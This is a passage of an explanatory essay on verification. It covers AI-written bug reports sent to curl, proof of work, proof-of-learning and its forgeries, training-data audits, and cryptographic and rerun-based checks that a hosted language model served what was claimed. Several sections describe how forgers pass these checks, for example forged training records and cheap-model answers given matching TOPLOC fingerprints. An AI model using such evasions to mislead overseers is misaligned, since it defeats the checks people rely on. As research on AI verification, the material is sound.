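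In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were AI slop and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four people spent half an hour to three hours each on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. At 20 reports per genuine vulnerability, that comes to 30 to 240 hours of work for each one.

Stenberg considered several remedies. HackerOne, the website that handled the reports, lowers the reputation of users who send bad ones, but they can open new accounts. He also considered charging a fee and refunding it for good reports, which would fit Spence's condition well. With a $50 fee, someone whose reports are good nine times in ten would lose an average of $5 per report, while someone whose reports are good one time in twenty would lose $47.50. But Stenberg thought a fee would be hostile for an open project, and neither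 curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting it. On 1 February 2026, curl instead ended its rewards and left HackerOne.

The curl project returned to HackerOne in March because GitHub, the code-hosting site it had used in the meantime, hadn't worked well enough. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), false reports were no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg mainly credits better AI tools for the change. Developers from more than 25 other projects told him they had seen the same trend. Ending the rewards probably wasn't the main reason, since it gave people less incentive to send reports, yet the number rose.

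Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by October, every recent bug report had involved AI to some extent. The reports were much too long, but they were usually accurate and often came with a *reproducer*, which is code that triggers the problem. Writing one used to be a difficult part of a researcher's job, and now it takes a prompt or two. A reproducer is therefore no longer evidence of much effort, but it is still good evidence of a bug because the maintainers can run it to check.

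A reproducer can't show whether a bug matters. In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five, as Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). It classified 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The number confirmed was low partly because the project had recently raised its standard for minor vulnerabilities.

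The number of accurate reports had become a problem. In mid-October, about ten were arriving each day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026. From October 26, the project began handling reports of low and medium severity in public so outsiders could help. Stenberg acknowledged in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this wouldn't reduce the work per report and would give attackers slightly more time. The project also limited contributors to two open code submissions each, after some sent long AI-written explanations of changes they didn't seem to understand. Even so, according to Stenberg's email of December 5, 2026, the team had to postpone work on another 25 findings from Anthropic's scanner in early December because a release was due.

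### Cheaper checking

Language models can check documents as well as write them. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will start to come with a checklist showing that several models have verified the facts and logic. He thinks models may turn out to be better at refereeing than at writing, which would help writers without credentials.

In Cunningham's simple model, a reader sees only the sum of a document's quality and its polish. If AI makes polish easy to produce, the sum is a weaker guide to quality, and the reader relies more on the author's reputation. If AI makes quality easy to observe directly, reputation matters less. The shift toward reputation on Freelancer.com fits the first half of the argument. The second half is still mostly a prediction, and Cunningham himself limits it. He expects reputation to matter more where the truth depends on facts in the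 outside world that are hard to check.

A model that reads code could probably have found the conference paper's hardcoded results in minutes. It would be less useful against the hospital's forger, whose tables already match the invented logs. A forger can also run the same model on a draft and keep revising until it passes. Revising doesn't help against a check that runs the program, because rewriting the draft won't make curl crash.

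## Proof of work and records of model training

A *proof of work* is a puzzle answer that takes a lot of computation to find but little to check. It is the only kind of artifact whose forgery cost F equals its production cost P by design, because any answer that passes the check is a real answer. The work itself is useless, however, so researchers have tried for years to get the same guarantee from useful work, including training AI models.

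### A hash puzzle step by step

The usual puzzle relies on a cryptographic hash function, whose output nobody can predict without computing it. Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, describe the standard version. With a target of 40 bits, it works like this:

1. The overseer sends the worker a new random string, called the challenge.
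2. The worker adds a string of its own to the challenge and hashes the two together.
3. If the hash starts with 40 zeros, the worker sends its string to the overseer. If not, it tries another string.
4. The overseer hashes the challenge and the string once, and counts the zeros.

Each bit of the hash is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a try succeeds with probability 1 in 2^40. The worker needs about 1.1 trillion hashes on average, while the overseer needs one to check the result. John D. Cook's *What is proof-of-work?* (2018) explains that whoever sets the puzzle can control its difficulty by changing the number of zeros required. Each extra zero doubles the average number of hashes the worker needs, but the check still takes one.

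A new challenge for each puzzle prevents copying, which was the easy way to fake the hospital's logs. An old answer is no more likely to fit a new challenge than a random string is.

The work needed varies a lot with luck. About one worker in ten will find an answer with less than a tenth of the average work, and one in twenty will need more than three times the average. The overseer can get a steadier measure by setting 1,024 puzzles of 30 zeros each. The average total is still 2^40 hashes, but the typical deviation falls to about 3% of that average. Checking then takes 1,024 hashes, a billionth of the work.

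All this assumes that nobody knows a better method than trying one string after another. Nobody has proved that for any hash function in use, though cryptographers have looked hard for shortcuts.

### From junk mail to digital money

Proof of work began as a way to discourage spam. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed requiring the sender of an email to first compute a moderately hard function. According to a lecture in the University of San Francisco's *CS686 BigData L15* (2017), such a function should take moderate effort to compute and little effort to check, and computing many values together should save no effort over computing them separately.

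One of Dwork and Naor's functions was the square root modulo a prime. Modulo 7, for example, 3 is a square root of 2, because 3 × 3 = 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. With a prime of 1,000 bits, finding a root takes roughly 1,000 multiplications and checking it takes one. A harder puzzle needs a longer prime, which also slows the check. Hashcash, which Adam Back introduced in 1997 without knowing of their work, avoided this problem by using hash puzzles. Bitcoin later used hash puzzles to decide who may add the next block of transactions to its ledger.

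Proof of work never did much to stop spam. In *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* (2018), Richard Clayton recalls that he and a colleague argued against it because spammers have more computers than honest senders do, including stolen ones. If each email takes 20 seconds of computing, an ordinary computer can send 4,320 emails a day, but a spammer with 10,000 stolen computers can send 43 million. A puzzle hard enough to stop the spammer would also stop everyone else, so it fails Spence's condition for an informative signal.

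Money depends on being costly to produce. Nick Szabo used the phrase *unforgeable costliness* for a property of gold and other things people have used as money. They are expensive to obtain, and nobody can fake them cheaply. He proposed a digital equivalent, bit gold, made from answers to computational puzzles. Unforgeable costliness keeps these answers scarce but doesn't make them useful, and Szabo himself warned against confusing cost with value.

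### What an answer proves

A correct answer is evidence that somebody did a certain amount of hashing, though the exact amount depends partly on luck. The worker may have bought the answer, so it doesn't show who did the hashing. It also doesn't show how much money or time the hashing took. A laptop doing 10 million hashes a second would need about 30 hours for the 40-bit puzzle, while a machine built for hashing, doing 200 trillion a second, would need about six thousandths of a second.

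The answer is also not evidence about any other work delivered with it. Suppose the hospital demands the forecasting report along with a puzzle answer that costs $900 to find. The honest contractor's costs rise from $1,000 to $1,900, while a contractor who forges the report for a reader who only skims it sees costs rise from $2 to $902. If the hospital pays $1,500, the honest contractor loses $400 and the forger still makes $598, so the puzzle has made things worse by leaving only forgers willing to take the job.

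### Proving that time has passed

Hash puzzles are poor evidence of how much time has passed, because a thousand machines finish about a thousand times faster than one. A *verifiable delay function* is a calculation whose steps have to happen one after another, but whose result is quick to check. A common design repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra machines don't help. If a squaring takes a microsecond, a billion of them take about 17 minutes.

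After T squarings, the worker has y = x^(2^T), modulo N. The overseer can check y using a method devised by the cryptographer Benjamin Wesolowski. The overseer chooses a random prime ℓ. The worker divides 2^T by ℓ, which gives a quotient q and a remainder r, and sends x^q. The overseer checks that (x^q)^ℓ × x^r equals y. For instance, if T and ℓ are both 5, 2^5 = 32 = 6 × 5 + 2, so the overseer checks that (x^6)^5 × x^2 equals x^32. For a billion squarings, this check takes a few hundred multiplications. A worker with the wrong y has almost no chance of passing, because it can't predict ℓ.

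Anyone who knows the prime factors of N can skip the squarings, so the method requires an N whose factors nobody knows. A faster chip also shortens the delay, but far less than a warehouse of machines shortens a hash puzzle. *Proofs of sequential work with unique proofs* (Zhang, 2019) studies a closely related kind of proof that also gives parallel machines no significant advantage.

If the overseer picks x at random and sends it at the start of a job, a correct y shows that at least 17 minutes have passed since then. The agent could still have spent those minutes squaring numbers on one processor while a language model invented the report on another.

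### Puzzles made of useful work

Dwork and Naor had already hoped for a function whose computation would serve some further purpose. Ball, Rosen and colleagues (2017), in *Proofs of Useful Work*, tried to build puzzles from problems that people might actually want solved. They used three problems that are central to the theory of algorithms:

- *Orthogonal Vectors*: given n lists of zeros and ones, are there two that never have a 1 in the same place?
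- *3SUM*: given n numbers, do any three add up to zero?
- *All-pairs shortest paths*: given a network of n points, how long is the shortest route between each pair?

The fastest known methods took about n² steps for the first two problems and n³ for the third. Computer scientists conjectured that no method could lower those exponents. Each version of the puzzle depends on the conjecture for its problem.

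These conjectures concern the hardest cases, but a puzzle has to be hard almost every time. Ball and colleagues met this requirement by translating a problem into a polynomial whose value at one point gives the answer, then asking for its values at other, random-looking points.

For example, suppose someone wants the value of the polynomial a × b at (3, 5). They pick a random direction, say (2, 1), and ask for the values one, two and three steps along it, at (5, 6), (7, 7) and (9, 8), which are 30, 49 and 72. Along a straight line this polynomial is a quadratic, so three values determine it, and its value at the starting point is 3 × 30 − 3 × 49 + 72 = 15. A worker who could evaluate the polynomial at random points with little computation could therefore solve even the hardest cases with little computation, which would refute the conjecture.

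The puzzles were less useful than the paper's title implied. With a million lists, the polynomial for Orthogonal Vectors has a degree of about 800, so recovering one useful answer takes about 800 evaluations, each roughly as much work as solving the problem directly. Reviewers also pointed out that a naive scheme already met the paper's definition of useful work. For instance, doing the useful task and then a separate hash puzzle of the same length only doubles the computation. According to Komargodski and colleagues, the researchers withdrew their claims of usefulness in a later version, which keeps the puzzles as ordinary proofs of work.

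### The refutations of October 2026

Two of the three conjectures have since turned out to be false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and for all-pairs shortest paths from 3 to 2.9995. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers then simplified and extended it. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

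In principle this removes the hardness guarantee for two versions of the puzzle, because that guarantee depended on the conjecture being true. It doesn't necessarily let anyone solve the puzzles faster, since the proof turns a fast way of solving the puzzle into a fast algorithm for 3SUM, but not the reverse. Someone could also recover a slightly weaker guarantee by conjecturing a slightly lower exponent.

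Almost nothing changes in practice. For a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM would reduce the number of steps by 1.6%. Halving the steps would take about 10^376 numbers, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. For shortest paths between a million points, the saving would be 0.7%. These figures overstate the savings, because they leave out the fixed factor by which the new method multiplies the number of steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call such factors enormous.

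The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture still stands, and the new technique doesn't appear to work on it. That version of the puzzle therefore keeps its guarantee, and so does later work that relies on the same conjecture, such as *Towards Permissionless Consensus in the Standard Model via Fine-Grained Complexity*, by Ball, Garay and colleagues. Bitcoin's puzzles never depended on any of the three. Still, nobody had found a much faster algorithm for 3SUM in decades, and many researchers took that as good evidence that it was hard. Every claim that F equals P depends on nobody having found a shortcut, and AI systems are now searching for shortcuts too.

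### Multiplying matrices for a living

*Proofs of Useless Work* (2020) criticizes two earlier schemes, one by Ball and colleagues, for dictating the problems, and argues that people should be able to submit tasks they value. Komargodski and colleagues allow this for matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in modern AI. In their scheme, each multiplication a company does for its own purposes also counts as a lottery ticket.

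The worker first adds random noise to the two matrices. The noise is calculated from the challenge and the matrices, so nobody can prepare the product in advance. The worker then multiplies the noisy matrices, hashes the result and wins if the hash is low enough. If the noise is completely random, removing it to recover the real product takes two more full multiplications, so an honest worker does three and a cheat who doesn't need the real product does one.

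Komargodski and colleagues therefore use noise with a simple structure (low rank), which takes little computing to remove. For matrices 40,000 numbers wide and noise of rank 200, each of the two multiplications that remove the noise takes about 1% as much computing as the main one. But simple noise creates another loophole, because a cheat could submit two matrices full of zeros and multiply only the noise. The scheme closes this loophole by hashing the intermediate results of a prescribed multiplication method as well as the final product, so a cheat has to go through the same steps as everyone else, even with zeros.

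This brings F close to P if a new conjecture about systems of random equations holds. But multiplying zeros earns as many tickets as multiplying anything else, so a winning ticket shows only that the worker multiplied matrices. Whether the product was useful depends on the worker's own interests.

Proof of work is also a weaker deterrent when the work is useful. Financial Cryptography's *More on Useful Proof of Work* (2014) points out that Bitcoin is secure because taking part costs money. If miners can sell the results of their computing for as much as it costs, an attacker can take part for free, though the proof is still good evidence of effort.

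*REM*, by Zhang, Eyal and colleagues, does without a puzzle. Instead, a secure part of an Intel processor reports how much useful computing it has done. An overseer who accepts the report is trusting the chip and its maker, so F is the cost of compromising them.

### Records of model training

The owner of a stolen AI model may want to prove who trained it, and a company that pays others for training may want to know that they did it. Training adjusts a model's parameters, or *weights*, in many small steps, each calculated from a batch of data. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed using a record of these steps as proof. The trainer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and notes which data it used in between. A verifier picks some of the checkpoints, repeats the training from each to the next, and compares the result with the saved checkpoint.

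Jia and colleagues wanted checking a training record to take less work than training, and forging one to take at least as much work as training. The first requirement is easy to meet, but the saving is modest compared with a hash puzzle, which takes one hash to check however hard it was to solve. In their main tests, training took 200 passes through the data, of 390 steps each. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, a verifier who repeats one stretch between checkpoints per pass has to run 20,000 of the 78,000 steps, or about a quarter of the training.

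A verifier also can't always insist on a perfect match, as the hospital's analyst could, because training on graphics processors is often not exactly repeatable. Jia and colleagues measured the error on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step on their smaller network gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the whole training, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, gave 0.955, so the repeat was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced this to 0.569, but they slowed training and made the model less accurate. As with simulations, a verifier therefore has to repeat short stretches and accept small differences.

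For the second requirement, Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from a finished model takes at least as much computing as training forwards. They tested several forgery strategies and found none that saved effort, but the tests didn't rule out strategies they hadn't thought of.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, soon produced forged records that passed the check and took less time to make than training would have, even when the forger used the slowest of four processors and the honest trainer used the fastest. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, then found that a verifier could stop those forgeries by requiring more frequent checkpoints, but other forgeries passed under every setting the team tried and took almost no computing. The team included all seven researchers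 who had proposed proof-of-learning.

| Work | Cost of forging a record, as a share of training cost |
|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | At least 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Roughly 17% and 38% on two standard image collections, 3% on part of a third |
| Fang and colleagues | At most about 0.3%, with a checkpoint every 100 steps |

The figures for Zhang and colleagues are estimates based on the range of record lengths for which their forgeries both passed the check and saved time. The figure for Fang and colleagues comes from counting operations. All three teams worked with image classifiers that are tiny by current standards, so the percentages might differ for a large language model. But the weakness is in the check, which has to tolerate some error for larger models too.

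Fang and colleagues suggested a stricter tolerance that stopped every forgery known at the time, but they couldn't prove that it would stop new ones. A proof would require an accurate theory of the random errors in training. It would also require knowing whether someone who has the finished weights can find a different but genuine training history with less computation than training takes. They found no practical way to do this in their experiments, but the question remains open.

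These results separate the effort of training a model from the effort of passing a check, which the original claim had combined. Training a model from scratch took as much computation as ever, but F still fell to almost nothing because it measures the effort needed to pass a particular check. A forger can exploit any error the verifier tolerates. Hash puzzles avoid this because an answer with 39 zeros is wrong.

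A forgery can be worth making even when it takes considerable effort. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) compares the effort of forging with that of honest training and notes that forging becomes rather pointless once it takes much more. That is true for a thief who only wants to claim a model, but someone with something to hide might be willing to do more work than honest training requires. As *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains, two acceptable records for the same model can list different training data, which would let a company deny having used particular examples.

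### Proving which data a model saw

A regulator might care more about what data a model was trained on than about who trained it. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) considers a company that trained its model and has the true record, but might hand over a different one. Shavit suggests that the company *commit* to its data and settings before training starts, for example by publishing their hashes, so that it can't choose data afterwards to fit the account it wants to give. This doesn't extend easily to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, because much of the data is created during training.

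Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed this approach later in 2023 under the name *proof-of-training-data*. The trainer commits to the random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Neural networks temporarily do better on examples they have just been trained on, so if the record lists a certain batch just before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should do unusually well on it. The verifier can test this just by running the model, which takes much less computing than repeating the training. In their experiments, these checks caught a wide range of false records, including every forgery then known from the work on proof-of-learning.

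That is a better result than proof-of-learning achieved, but it too covers only the forgeries that people had tried. Small omissions are also harder to catch. Shavit's definition counts a record as false only if it differs from the true one by more than a set amount, so a company might stay below the limit while leaving out a few hundred documents, which could be the ones the regulator is looking for.

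In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include partial retraining among the ways countries could check each other's compliance with AI rules. They list detecting code and data designed to fool this check as an unsolved problem, and expect that countries could get around such checks until research makes substantial progress.

They also propose measuring what data centers consume, because even a perfect record covers only the training that a company declares. Suppose meters show that a data center used 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity in a month, while the declared training runs, repeated in part on trusted machines, account for 7. The inspectors could then ask about the remaining 3. To hide an undeclared run, the company would have to tamper with the meters or claim that its declared runs were less efficient than they were. The inspectors therefore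 also need a good independent estimate of how much electricity each run should take.

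## Verifiable computation

Proof-of-learning failed because its designers had to guess the least work a forger would need to do. Researchers in *verifiable computation* try to avoid that guess. For some calculations, an overseer can calculate the chance that a false result passes, and sometimes that figure holds even if the forger has unlimited computing power.

### Checking a matrix product

The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published one of the simplest checks of this kind in 1977. Suppose a worker claims to have multiplied two *matrices*, A and B, each a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 whole numbers, and delivers the product C. By the schoolbook method, each of the 100 million entries in C takes 10,000 multiplications, so the whole job takes a trillion. The overseer can check the result like this:

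1. Draw up a random list, r, of 10,000 zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and compare the two answers.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes 100 million multiplications, so a round takes about 300 million. If C is correct, the two answers always agree.

If C is wrong anywhere, they differ at least half the time. Say the entry in row 5, column 8 is too big by 3. Changing the eighth number in r from 0 to 1 then shifts that row's total error by 3, whatever the row's other errors add up to. The total can't be zero in both cases, and the two cases are equally likely. A wrong C therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and 20 rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. The 20 rounds take 6 billion multiplications, or 0.6% of the work of multiplying the matrices.

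The overseer has to choose r after receiving C. A worker who knew r in advance could multiply B by r and then A by the result, which takes 200 million multiplications, and fill in a fake C that gives the right answer for r. For a one-round check, F would be about a five-thousandth of P.

When r is unpredictable, passing the check is strong evidence that the result is correct, but no evidence of how much work went into it or where it came from. The same is true of a tiny residual when a solution is substituted into an equation. A solution to a hash puzzle is strong evidence of work, but no evidence that any claim is true.

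### Interactive proofs

In the 1980s, computer scientists extended this idea from single calculations to conversations. In an *interactive proof*, a *prover* makes a claim, and a *verifier* with much less computing power asks the prover random questions. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can always, or nearly always, convince the verifier of a true claim. *Soundness* means that the verifier accepts a false claim only with a small, stated probability, whatever the prover does. Debate between AI systems adapts this arrangement.

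The *sum-check protocol*, which dates from around 1990, lets a verifier check the sum of a huge number of terms without adding them up. As a small example, let g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four values, 1, 1, 3 and 6, add up to 11, but a cheating prover claims 12.

1. The verifier asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a formula in x. The true formula is 2 + 7x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. That would expose the lie, so the prover sends 2 + 8x, whose values add up to 12.
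2. The verifier picks a random value for x that needn't be 0 or 1, say 5. The prover's formula gives 42 there, so the prover now has to defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 42. It is really 37.
3. The verifier asks for g(5, y) as a formula in y. The truth is 11 + 15y, but the prover needs a total of 42 and sends 11 + 20y.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 3. The prover's formula gives 71. The verifier works out g(5, 3) itself, gets 56, and rejects the claim.

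Each lie forces another, as with Yudkowsky's man who invented a business trip, and the last one is about something the verifier can check. The prover escapes only if a random number lands where a false line crosses the true one, and two different lines cross at most once. Real protocols keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. If that leaves two billion possible numbers, the prover's chance of escaping is at most one in two billion per round. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds, so with lines like these a false total passes at most about once in 70 million attempts.

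Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that sum-checks suit neural networks because most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and every entry in a matrix product is a sum. A prover can also chain sum-checks, reducing a claim about the network's output to a claim about the layer before it, and so on back to the input.

The soundness of Freivalds' check and of sum-check holds against any prover, because it depends only on the verifier's random choices.

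### Proofs that fit in a file

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who asked the questions, since anyone else might suspect that the prover knew them beforehand. The verifier also has to compute the final value itself, and for a language model that value depends on billions of weights. Cryptographers deal with both problems with hash functions.

The prover makes a *commitment* to the weights. It encodes them so that changing any part would alter a large share of the encoded version, then hashes that version into one short string, which the verifier keeps. The verifier can later ask for the encoded data at a few random positions and check the replies against the string.

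In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed that the prover compute each of the verifier's questions by hashing everything it has sent so far. The prover can't tailor a message to the next question, because changing the message changes the question. The conversation becomes a file that anyone can check later. If the file is short and quick to check, it is a *succinct non-interactive argument*. If it also reveals nothing except that the claim is true, it is *zero-knowledge*.

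Cryptographers say "argument" instead of "proof" when the guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power. A prover who generates its own questions can keep trying until it gets easy ones. A one-in-a-million chance of accepting a false C was low enough for the matrix product but would be too high here, because a forger could make small changes to C and expect one false version to pass after about a million tries.

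The chance that a forgery passes on any one try therefore has to be far smaller. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system with an error of 2^-103, or about one in 10^31. Part of that margin comes from a proof of work. The prover has to solve a 30-bit hash puzzle before learning which positions it must reveal, so each new try takes about a billion hashes. A forger who computed 2^60 hashes would still have about one chance in nine trillion of succeeding.

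These figures are based on the assumptions that the hash function has no exploitable pattern and that nobody can find two sets of data with the same hash. For a 256-bit hash, the best known general method of finding such a pair requires about 2^128 hashes, which would take a machine doing 200 trillion hashes a second 54 quadrillion years. As with hash puzzles, nobody has proved that there is no shortcut. Some systems rely instead on the difficulty of problems about elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could solve.

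Under these assumptions, F for a false claim is the effort needed to break the cryptography, regardless of how much work the artifact reports, so forging a proof of ten seconds of computing is about as hard as forging a proof of a year of it.

### Proving what a language model did

Customers of hosted language models have reason to want such proofs, because the provider might use a smaller model than it advertises, round off the weights to save money, or make a mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that host the open model Kimi K2. Some hosts' versions matched a reference version's tool calling only 61% to 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it.

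The time this takes has fallen quickly. The last column of the table shows the proving time per *token* (a word or piece of a word) the model processed.

| System | Model and number of weights | Hardware | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | One A100 graphics processor | 0.39 |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | Ordinary processors | 0.68 |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | Ordinary processors | 0.34 |
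| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 graphics processor | 0.019 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor | 0.023 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which 16 billion are active per token | One H100 graphics processor | 0.009 |

The figures come from Solberg and from Xia and colleagues. Solberg finds that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM after adjusting for model size, though part of the gain comes from a newer graphics processor. Karvonen and colleagues report that another system from 2025 took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

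The systems prove different things. Sable's proof covers a whole reply, including the random word choices and the decision to stop. By default, a proof from Anthropic's FlashProve covers only the most likely next token after a 1,024-token passage. However, FlashProve hides the model's weights, while about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal them, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

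Proving still takes much more computing than running the model. It takes 41 to 50 times as much for Sable, and 70 to 95 times as much for FlashProve, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Training is harder to prove. Xia and colleagues found that proving one step of a simple kind of fine-tuning takes about 1,000 times as much computing as running it.

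Most of this burden falls on the prover. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents to make. To check it, the verifier needs 19 seconds on one processor core and space for a 135 MiB file. In the hospital's case, running the agent cost $100. If all of that was spent on the language model, proving every token at Sable's ratio would cost roughly $4,100 to $5,000, several times the price of the whole study. The hospital would then know which model had written the report, but not whether the sixty training runs had taken place.

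### The trouble with rounding

Proofs of this kind need exact whole numbers, but language models have the same rounding problem as simulations. Their results can even depend on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different answers.

FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the model with a whole-number version. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 had a different most likely next token from the original at 13.7% of positions, and that its score on a standard knowledge test fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. FlashProve's version of its own model differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text.

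Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that providers don't run the whole-number version. An honest provider's ordinary model will sometimes give a different answer from the version in the proof, and the provider then can't prove its answer. Solberg's solution is to have providers serve the whole-number version. With one user, his software for this is about as fast as a common 8-bit version of the model, and with 32 users it runs at 79% of that version's speed. This answers the objection for providers willing to accept the loss in accuracy, but many of the companies selling the best models probably aren't.

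Working with remainders also lets a prover pass off one number as another. Modulo 7, for example, 5 and 12 are the same, so a prover whose calculation gave 12 could claim it gave 5. Sable works modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, and some totals inside a language model can reach half of that, so Sable also has to prove that each quantity stays within bounds. If a designer forgets one of these bounds, a cheating prover could change the computation and still pass, however good the cryptography is.

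### Proving only a sample

Song avoids the whole-number version by leaving the provider's software as it is and proving only randomly chosen pieces of the computation, each to within a rounding tolerance. If half of the pieces are bad, the chance that 105 samples all miss them is 2^-105. Even a provider that tries 2^64 times then has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of succeeding. The system takes three such sets of samples, each for a different part of the work.

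But a provider that skips just under half of the computation is within the default limit and may pass every time. Lowering the limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and increases the work of proving 6.6-fold. Song argues that most realistic cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model, would spoil far more than half of the pieces. He also excludes some unusual tricks, including one that could save an estimated 92% of the work on the earlier part of a text. The full prover is slow, taking 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

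*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that is much faster than a full proof but gives a weaker guarantee. The provider commits to every value the model computes, and the client inspects random paths through those values. For a 7-billion-weight model, committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof by zkLLM takes 388 seconds. The files are larger, at 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB. A single wrong value could easily escape notice, so the method is best for audits and for providers who would lose a lot if caught.

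### Rerunning the model

An overseer who has the weights can rerun a random sample of prompts instead of requiring a proof. If 1% of a provider's answers are fake, 300 checks will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Rerunning also takes less computing than the original job, because a model generates an answer one token at a time but can process a finished one all at once. Karvonen and colleagues say this is often three to five times faster.

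Here again, rounding can keep an honest rerun from matching the original. *TOPLOC* (2025) deals with this by comparing the model's internal values, called *activations*, instead of its words. The provider encodes the positions and sizes of the largest activations as a polynomial. The overseer reruns the model on the same text and checks that the largest activations from the rerun are close enough to the provider's. The encoding takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space the activations would need.

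In its own tests, *TOPLOC* detected every changed model, prompt or level of precision and raised no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues say its fixed thresholds miss small changes, such as rounding the weights more coarsely. More fundamentally, they point out that a matching fingerprint shows that the model could have read the text, but not that it wrote it. A provider could write an answer with a cheap model, have the advertised model read it once, and send a matching fingerprint. Because reading is much faster than writing, F would be perhaps a fifth to a third of P, plus the small cost of the cheap model.

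Karvonen and colleagues propose *Token-DiFR*, which checks the choice of tokens directly. A model scores every possible next token, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the overseer start from the same random seed, they add the same numbers, and in the team's tests they chose the same token more than 98% of the time.

When the provider's word differs from the overseer's, the overseer measures the gap between the two words' totals. Suppose the overseer calculates totals of 8.31 for "clinic" and 8.29 for "hospital", and the provider chose "hospital". Rounding could explain that gap of 0.02, but not the much larger gap if the provider had chosen a word with a total of 3.10. The overseer averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with an honest setup's. With 300 tokens, this distinguished models with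 weights rounded to 4 bits from honest ones almost perfectly. Subtler changes were harder to detect. A slight increase in the randomness of one model's word choice was difficult to tell from normal variation when honest providers might be using either of two kinds of graphics processor.

Rerunning has already been useful in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a reasoning model on answers generated by computers the organizers didn't control. Validators checked TOPLOC fingerprints up to 100 times faster than those computers generated the answers, and penalized invalid batches. They could also check only a random sample of batches, because the computers' owners couldn't predict which ones they would choose.

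### Trusted hardware

Some modern chips can run a program in a sealed environment and sign a statement identifying it, using a key built in by the manufacturer. Unlike generating a proof, this adds little computation. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), it can show that nobody has tampered with the code and that the expected model is loaded, but current versions don't suit the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

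The same report says that these chips offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, explicitly excludes such attacks from what its H100 chip protects against. That may be acceptable to a hospital renting computers from a large cloud company, but it is a bigger problem when the suspected cheat owns the building the chips are in.

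| Method | What the overseer needs | What the overseer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a sample | The weights and the full prompts | Its own computers, and that the provider couldn't predict the sample |
| TOPLOC | The weights, the full text and the fingerprints | Its own computers, the thresholds, and that the model also wrote the text |
| Token-DiFR | The weights, the full text and the random seed | A reference version, test data from honest hardware, and that the provider didn't pick the seed to suit itself |
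| Trusted hardware | The chip's signed statement | The chip's maker, its software and keys, and whoever has physical access |
| Cryptographic proof | The provider's commitment and the proof | The hardness assumptions, and that the proof system has no bugs |

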